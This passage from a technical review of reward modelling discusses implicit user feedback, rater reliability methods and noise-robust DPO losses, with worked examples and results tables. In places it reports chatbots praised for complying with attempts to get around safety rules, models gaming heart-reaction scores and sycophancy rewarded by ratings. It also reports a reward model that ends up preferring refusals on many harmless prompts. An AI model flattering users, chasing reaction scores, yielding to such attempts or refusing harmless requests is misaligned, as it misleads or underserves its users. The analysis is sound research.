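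It is a coincidence that the 68.8 percent is so close to the 68 percent from the three-day retest of chatbot answers. Kirk and colleagues compared two formats in the same sitting, so their figure shows how much the answer depends on how the question is asked, along with some carelessness, but not whether people would rank the models the same way a week later.

Participants' behaviour predicted their favourite model much less reliably. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched the favourite they named in only about 30 to 39 percent of cases.

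### Satisfaction inferred from the next message

That weak match is a problem for developers who want to use implicit feedback, which they infer from what users do or write next. Implicit feedback is attractive because users don't have to press a button. If a user replies to the tax explanation with "That's last year's rate", the developer learns what was wrong with the explanation.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' messages in two public collections of conversations. One came from a site where people compare chatbots, and the other from WildChat, a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations. In the 109 conversations they read closely, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction, a rephrased request or a demand for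 missing information.

Users rarely praised chatbots, and sometimes praised them for the wrong behaviour. Prompts whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising chatbots for going along with improper requests. In the comparison data, many of these users were trying to get around the chatbot's safety rules. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore teach it to comply with some harmful requests. Complaints were less affected, since refusals made up under 3 percent of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

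Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on answers that had drawn complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the same prompts, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two smaller models on the results. They also tried KTO, the method for training directly on labels such as thumbs, with praise as the good label and complaints as the bad one. These are the results for the WildChat data, where higher scores are better:

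| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but hurt on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. With the other dataset, it also hurt on WildBench, but it helped only one of the two models on MT-Bench. Much of the gain over the untrained models must come from copying a stronger model, which happened whether or not that model saw the complaint.

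Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request is already precise. Some of the apparent complaints may also have been new requests. If a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on one axis, the first chart may have matched the original request exactly. Training the model to add the label unprompted would annoy users who don't want one, even though it would suit this user.

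A person or a model also has to recognize the feedback. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in the conversations, it found only 36 percent of the feedback that human readers had identified.

### WildReward's five levels of satisfaction

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) got better results from WildChat by training a reward model instead of training on the messages directly. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified 82 percent as neutral, 17 percent as negative and 1 percent as positive. The same model then sorted follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

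Peng and colleagues dropped most of the neutral messages and numbered the other four levels from 1 to 4. They relabeled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the same user had reacted well to a similar request within two turns. This left 186,000 rated answers. Their reward model uses ordinal regression, so only the order of the levels matters.

On the hard part of one benchmark, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the reward model scored 69.7 percent, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models. But on RewardBench it scored 86.0 percent, lower than seven of the eight. When Peng and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. They also found that, for the same number of ratings, data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

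The levels depend on a debatable interpretation of what people write. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as engagement, and therefore as positive, while Liu and colleagues count a request for information missing from the answer as a complaint. A user who asks "And what if I'm self-employed?" after a tax explanation might be interested or pointing out a gap, so the same message could be labeled praise in one dataset and criticism in the other.

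Refusals show how sensitive a reward model can be to a few such labels. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, which teaches the reward model that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for these cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 percent of the dataset. The table shows how often their smaller reward model then preferred the right answer:

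| Prompt | Right answer | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Refusal | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Harmless | Normal answer | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The correction more than tripled the reward model's accuracy on dangerous prompts, but the model then scored a refusal above a normal answer for 28 percent of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues emphasize the gain in accuracy. A chatbot trained with the corrected model might become safer but also refuse many reasonable requests.

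### Corrections for missing feedback

Most satisfied users leave no trace at all, not even in their next message. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction for signals such as copying an answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that people copy an answer only if they are satisfied with it and are also inclined to act:

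copied = satisfied × inclined to act

Each factor is 0 or 1. A copied answer must have satisfied the user, but an answer that nobody copied could belong to any of three groups. The user may have been satisfied but not inclined to copy it, dissatisfied but otherwise inclined, or neither. ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate the probability s that a user is satisfied and another to estimate the probability a that the user is inclined to act. Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probability that an uncopied answer satisfied the user is then

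s(1 − a) / (1 − sa)

Suppose two answers each have an 80 percent chance of being satisfactory (s = 0.8). The first is a factual summary, which satisfied users copy 90 percent of the time (a = 0.9). If a user doesn't copy it, the probability that it was satisfactory drops to 0.08 / 0.28, or 29 percent. The second is a reply in a casual chat, which satisfied users copy only 10 percent of the time (a = 0.1). If a user doesn't copy that one, the probability is still 0.72 / 0.92, or 78 percent. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as training labels instead of treating every uncopied answer as bad.

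Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known ratings by hiding most of the positive ones, with a probability that varied between answers. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained. Models that treated missing feedback as negative explained 12, 15 and 55 percent on the three datasets. ImplicitRM explained 31, 52 and 79 percent, 3 to 5 percentage points more than the best alternative.

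A weakness of the method with real users is that the data show only how often people copy an answer. That rate is the product of s, the probability that the answer satisfies a user, and a, the probability that a satisfied user copies it. A copy rate of 8 percent fits equally well if 80 percent of users are satisfied and 10 percent of those copy the answer, or if 10 percent are satisfied and 80 percent of those copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but copying data alone can't guarantee that they are.

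The simulations also assumed more feedback than real users give. Even in the sparsest test, a tenth of satisfied users left feedback. If most of Meta's users were satisfied, only about one in a thousand gave a heart. The method also treats every copied answer as approved, although people sometimes copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is.

To get feedback that users can't skip, Chang and colleagues tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbots' answers, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. With this information, predictions of which of two answers a worker preferred were right about 64 percent of the time, up from about 55 percent. This gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using the same data they later tested on. Mouse movements mattered most for long answers, which people have to scroll through.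 Reading time can also mislead, since a confusing paragraph may hold attention longer than a clear one.

### Why a good forecast can be a poor target

Better corrections would make forecasts of users' reactions more accurate, but Meta's forecasts were already accurate when Han and colleagues tested them, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the model. Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts. Among such models, a warm farewell mostly appears when a conversation has gone well, so it helps to predict a heart. A model trained to earn hearts can add the farewell even when the conversation has gone poorly, and the forecast then no longer reflects quality.

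A more accurate reward model might predict that users won't give a heart to a goodbye sent in reply to a greeting. But greater accuracy wouldn't help with sycophancy. PRISM-X's participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models, so a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still reward flattery. To avoid this, the developer needs some measure of users' interests other than their immediate reactions.

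Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to screen new models before release, but only together with checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Screening optimizes for the score less strongly than training does, but a company that tests ten candidates every month and always releases the one with the most predicted hearts will still select for models that say farewell more often, though more slowly than training would.

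More meaningful long-term outcomes, such as whether users stay, are also difficult to use. Han and colleagues found that they can be much harder to predict from a chatbot's answers than heart reactions are. Developers tend to predict immediate reactions best, but users give these before they know whether, for example, the chatbot's tax advice was right.

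## Methods that correct for unreliable ratings

Developers can delete doubtful ratings before training, estimate how reliable each rater is, or change the loss so that wrong ratings affect the model less. Each approach assumes something about which ratings are wrong, and can make the data worse if that assumption is false.

### Filtering

Filtering can discard much of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study with the three-day retest, kept only 291 of its 972 judgments, or 30 percent, after removing faulty ones, ties and slight preferences. Requiring annotators to agree also discards many judgments. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) report in *PLC-DPO* that in MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers, the annotators were unanimous on only 4,413 pairs.

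Filtering assumes that the judgments it removes are mostly errors. Suppose three people judge every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree:

| Difference between the answers | Raters who choose the more popular answer | Pairs kept | Kept pairs won by the more popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is obviously broken | 95% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| One contains a subtle error | 60% | 28% | 77% |
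| One is short, the other thorough | 75% | 44% | 96% |

If 60 percent of raters notice the subtle error, the filter makes the labels more accurate but discards 72 percent of these pairs. If a dataset started with equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, only a quarter of the remaining pairs would contain subtle errors, which are the ones a reward model has most trouble with.

In the last row, raters make no errors. A quarter of them prefer short answers, but short answers win only 4 percent of the pairs that remain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this triples the gap between the two answers' scores, from 1.1 to 3.3. Removing inconsistent raters carries a similar risk, since the more consistent annotators in PluriHarms also judged requests more harshly.

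A developer with only one judgment per pair can't filter by agreement, but can use the model being trained to find labels that are probably wrong. ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, drops the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss, because wrong labels tend to produce high loss. In a test with artificially reversed labels, about 60 percent of the dropped pairs had been reversed, compared with 34 percent when using the ordinary DPO loss. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this can remove an important prompt, such as one about occupational discrimination, because its label was wrong. To compensate, they have the model write new answers to the dropped prompts and add pairs in which an original answer is preferred to a new one.

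The filter itself contributed modestly. It raised one model's win rate from 86.3 to 88.1 percent when 40 percent of labels were reversed, and added 0.3 points when none were.

### Estimating each rater's errors

A developer can keep disputed pairs and estimate which raters' votes deserve more trust. A rater's confusion matrix records how often they give each label for each true preference. Nobody knows the true preferences, so the usual method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at them. It estimates the matrices from that guess, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats both steps.

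Suppose raters X, Y and Z judge the same 20 pairs. The majority chooses answer A in 10 pairs and B in the other 10. Treating the majority's choice as the first guess gives these counts:

| Rater | Chose A when the majority chose A | Chose B when the majority chose B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Y | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Z | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Y chooses A too readily, perhaps because A is usually longer. In one pair, X chose B while Y and Z chose A. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063. If B is better, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108. Since A and B were equally common in the first guess, the probability that B is better is 0.108 / (0.063 + 0.108), or 63 percent, so the method now favours B even though A won the vote.

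In another pair, only X chose A. The same calculation leaves B ahead at 61 percent because Y chooses B less often, so Y's vote for B carries more information. A single accuracy figure for Y would not capture this difference.

The next round counts the first disputed pair as 63 percent B and 37 percent A. Updating all 20 pairs this way lowers Y's estimated rate of recognizing a better B from 0.60 to 0.55. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing.

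Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this method to preference data, with ties as a third label. They then dropped every pair whose most likely label was a tie. During training, they gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed, so an evenly split pair counted a little over half as much as a unanimous one.

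They used helpfulness judgments from MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The baselines were DPO and two related methods with different losses, SimPO and IPO, all trained on a simple vote. The table shows how often the answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model according to an AI judge, after an adjustment for length. The first number in each cell is for the simple vote and the second for the correction:

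| Training | MultiPref, Llama 8B | MultiPref, Qwen 7B | HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | HelpSteer2, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 49.1% | 30.3% | 49.1% |
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3% | 50.8 → 52.0% | 28.8 → 31.8% | 44.3 → 46.4% |
| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3% | 73.1 → 80.1% | 28.6 → 40.3% | 31.0 → 38.5% |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9% | 54.6 → 55.8% | 38.7 → 38.8% | 47.6 → 48.2% |

The correction helped in all 12 cases and raised 20 of the 24 results on the study's other two measures. But its gains with DPO and IPO were at most 3 points. On HelpSteer2, every Qwen model did worse after training than before, with or without the correction.

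Some of the gain may come from filtering. On MultiPref, the full method classed 29 percent of pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent for the simple vote, and so removed about 1,750 more pairs. Huang and colleagues tested one alternative, which was to drop the pairs that annotators were least confident about. This raised the DPO result for Llama from 35.6 to only 36.1 percent, compared with 38.3 percent for the full method. A closer test would have dropped as many pairs as the full method did, choosing those with the narrowest votes.

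The method also requires enough labels from each rater and a record of who gave each label. Most MultiPref raters with very low reliability estimates had judged too few pairs for a sound estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations, from first to sixth, as a separate rater. They found that these six "raters" scored differently, but each may combine labels from many people.

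Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model's own predictions as evidence about each label, so one judgment per pair is enough. Suppose a rater with an estimated reliability of 0.8 prefers an answer that the model gives only a 30 percent chance of being better. The probability that the label is right is then

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The method then estimates each rater's reliability as the average of these probabilities over all their labels. It improved win rates by up to 7 points on the benchmark that Huang and colleagues also used. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers raters' true reliability, but only if the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. If the model has learned a bias toward long answers, the method will assign lower reliability to raters who prefer short ones. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference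 Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) presents a method that uses a second training objective to learn a weight for each preference pair, rather than a reliability for each rater.

### When most raters share a bias

Rater models that start from a majority vote measure agreement with other raters, not accuracy. Suppose rater X checks facts, while raters Y and Z are swayed by a confident tone, as many crowd workers were in the experiment on assertive answers. On pairs where the more confident answer is wrong, X picks the correct answer 90 percent of the time, and Y and Z each pick it 10 percent.

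If the method starts from the majority vote, it will converge on roughly the opposite conclusion, that Y and Z are right 90 percent of the time and X 10 percent. The mistake can't be detected from the votes, because both explanations fit them equally well. Swapping "better" and "worse" throughout the calculation leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

The correction then does more harm than a simple vote. If Y and Z choose the confident answer, the odds in its favour are 81 to 1 (9 × 9). X's vote for the correct answer raises those odds to 729 to 1, because the method now treats X as usually wrong. Independently checking the answers in a few pairs would expose the mistake.

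### Two ways to change the loss

A developer can also leave every label in place and change what the model learns from it. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO loss when w is the answer recorded as preferred and l is the other, and let L(l, w) be the loss with the two swapped. Label smoothing mixes them:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead:

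unbiased loss = [(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Both formulas assume that every choice has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the answers contain, and that the developer knows ε.

One pair is enough to check the second formula. Suppose the rater prefers A, the model scores A 1 point above B, and ε is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.313 if the dataset records A as preferred and 1.313 if it records B. The average in the table gives the first case a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2:

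| Loss | A recorded | B recorded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Smoothed | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| Unbiased | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

The unbiased loss averages 0.313, exactly what the ordinary loss would be without errors.

Label smoothing moves the average further from its noise-free value. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of raters prefer A, random reversals shrank the learned gap between the scores from 1.39 to 0.75. Smoothing with the same ε shrinks it again, to 0.44. Smoothing does limit the effect of any single label, because it stops pushing the two scores apart once the model assigns probability 1 − ε to the labeled preference.

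The unbiased loss becomes unstable as ε approaches 0.5. At ε = 0.49, the loss is −24.2 if the dataset records A and 25.8 if it records B. The average is still 0.313, but estimating it takes a very large amount of data. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the loss values small and doesn't change which model is best, as Chowdhury and colleagues note, but it shrinks the useful signal by the same factor.

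A second problem, possible at any noise rate, is that a large model may keep widening the gap between two answers. The ordinary loss pushes the answers apart less as the gap grows, but the unbiased loss adds a constant push of ε / (1 − 2ε), or 0.33 when ε is 0.2. Reversed labels on similar pairs are supposed to counteract this push. If the model can memorize each pair separately and each has only one label, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for the trained model's reward covers a simpler kind of model.

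Their experiments were nevertheless encouraging. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews after reversing 40 percent of the labels, and scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the unbiased loss 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The test was favourable because the researchers knew the noise rate and had removed close pairs. On Anthropic's human choices, they report that DPO improved on a 7-billion-parameter starting model by 45.8 percent, label smoothing by 39.2 percent and the unbiased loss by 51.2 percent.

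### Where the noise rate comes from

Chowdhury and colleagues didn't know the error rate ε for the human choices, so they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out choices. The held-out choices contain errors too, but random errors don't change which model scores higher. If ε is 0.2, a model that predicts 80 percent of true preferences matches 68 percent of the recorded choices, and one that predicts 70 percent matches 62 percent. A shared bias does distort the comparison, because a model that reproduces the bias matches more labels. The value of ε that trains the best model also may not be the true error rate.

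A developer could instead estimate ε from a retest or by having experts check a sample. But estimates from the chatbot retest ranged from 0.08 to 0.32, depending on how one treats ties and difficult pairs. In a retest, weak preferences also count as errors, and correcting for these makes the preferences look stronger than they are.

ROPO's loss does not require knowing ε, the probability that a preference label is reversed. The loss consists mostly of σ(−d), the probability the model assigns to the recorded loser being the better answer, where d is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. Because σ(−d) and σ(d) add up to 1, random reversals change the average of this term to (1 − 2ε)σ(−d) + ε. The same value of d minimizes this average for any ε below 0.5. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) places ROPO in a wider family of losses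 with this symmetry.

However, the loss σ(−d) captures only which answer is more popular. Even if people split 51 to 49, it is smallest when the model is certain that the majority's answer is better. Liang and colleagues therefore keep a small amount of the ordinary DPO loss, partly because less extreme probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities.

They compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. These are win rates against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4:

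| Labels reversed | DPO | Smoothed | Unbiased | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 59.4% | 62.4% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 54.4% | 77.8% |
| 40% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 75.8% |

The unbiased loss beat DPO only at the highest noise rate. ROPO scored far higher even without added noise, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original labels contained many errors. Another possible reason is that ROPO also trains on the new answers it generates. When Liang and colleagues tested ROPO's parts separately on another dataset, the new loss alone raised results by 3.7 points with 40 percent of labels reversed but lowered them by 1.4 points with none reversed.

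### A comparison across datasets

Cho and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. They also introduced a method of their own, PLC-DPO. It uses the model's current scores to judge whether each label is probably right, reversed or close to a tie, and then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages a large gap. The table shows average win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the same data, so 50 percent means no improvement:

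| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |

Two other robust methods averaged 49.7 and 50.3 percent. "rDPO" usually refers to the unbiased loss, but the list of baselines cites a paper on controlling length for it, so the rDPO row may describe a different method.

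PLC-DPO has the best average, though it was no better than DPO on two of the four datasets. Small differences in this table mean little, because the random seed alone can change the win rate. When Cho and colleagues retrained ordinary DPO with three random seeds and compared the resulting models with one of the three, the average win rate was 47.6 percent on one benchmark and 41.3 percent on another. Most of the tests also used a reward model as the judge, which has its own biases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO scored 56.8 percent on one benchmark and ROPO scored 56.5 percent.

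Robust methods helped mainly when the labels were noisy. With the original labels on Nectar, ROPO won only 26 percent of comparisons with DPO, but it won 69 percent after Cho and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern on a task about setting priorities in health work. Without added noise, DPO scored 55.0 and two robust methods scored 40.0 and 35.3. With a low level of noise, DPO fell to 45.0, while the robust methods reached 54.8 and 63.9. A developer who doesn't know how noisy the labels are can therefore lose more performance by using a robust method than by leaving the errors uncorrected.

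### Why human errors are harder to correct

Most tests of these correction methods reverse labels at random, so pairs in which one output is clearly better are mislabeled as often as close pairs. Wrong labels on the clear pairs are easy to spot. People make more of their mistakes on close pairs, where errors are hardest to find.

Cho and colleagues' results show that reversed labels were easier for PLC-DPO to detect than near-ties. After they reversed 20 percent of labels, the method gave the reversed ones an average weight of 0.47 for "probably reversed", compared with 0.20 for the other labels. On MultiPref, it responded only slightly to human uncertainty, giving "close to a tie" a weight of 0.100 when most annotators had called the pair a tie and 0.081 when they were unanimous.

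Raters also tend to err in the same direction, and a correction for random reversals makes such errors worse. In the earlier example, a confident tone raised the share of raters choosing a wrong tax answer from 38 to 62 percent. If the developer assumes that ε is 0.2, the unbiased loss treats the 62 percent as (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 70 percent, so the trained model prefers the wrong answer more strongly than the raters did.

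### Collecting cleaner labels

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend removing avoidable errors before they enter the data. They begin with the type of task, because it affects whether disagreement is an error. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement means someone made a mistake. Whether a sentence is sexist depends on the reader's experience and beliefs, so developers should keep the spread of answers. Many tasks, such as labelling an ambiguous image, fall in between.

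Kraus and Kroll suggest holding practice rounds in which raters can ask questions, and keeping tasks short because tired people make more mistakes. They advise running a small pilot and examining each disagreement to find out whether the design, the guidelines or a real difference of opinion caused it. They also recommend agreement measures that correct for chance.

They warn against writing ever stricter rules to raise agreement between raters. Researchers at UCLA once pursued high agreement when classifying violence on television, and their raters ended up agreeing on a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

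For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll recommend recruiting people who resemble the product's users, and more of them when opinions are likely to differ. They followed this advice to choose between two filters for a company chatbot. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged as controversial and asked 80 people matched to the chatbot's users whether each question called for an opinion or a value judgment. Most answers were yes, so they chose the stricter filter.

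The study didn't compare raters with and without practice rounds or short tasks, so it doesn't show how many errors these measures prevent. Agreement between participants was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21) even after training and an attention check. Kraus and Kroll expect people to differ on such questions. But nobody answered the same question twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement was error rather than opinion.
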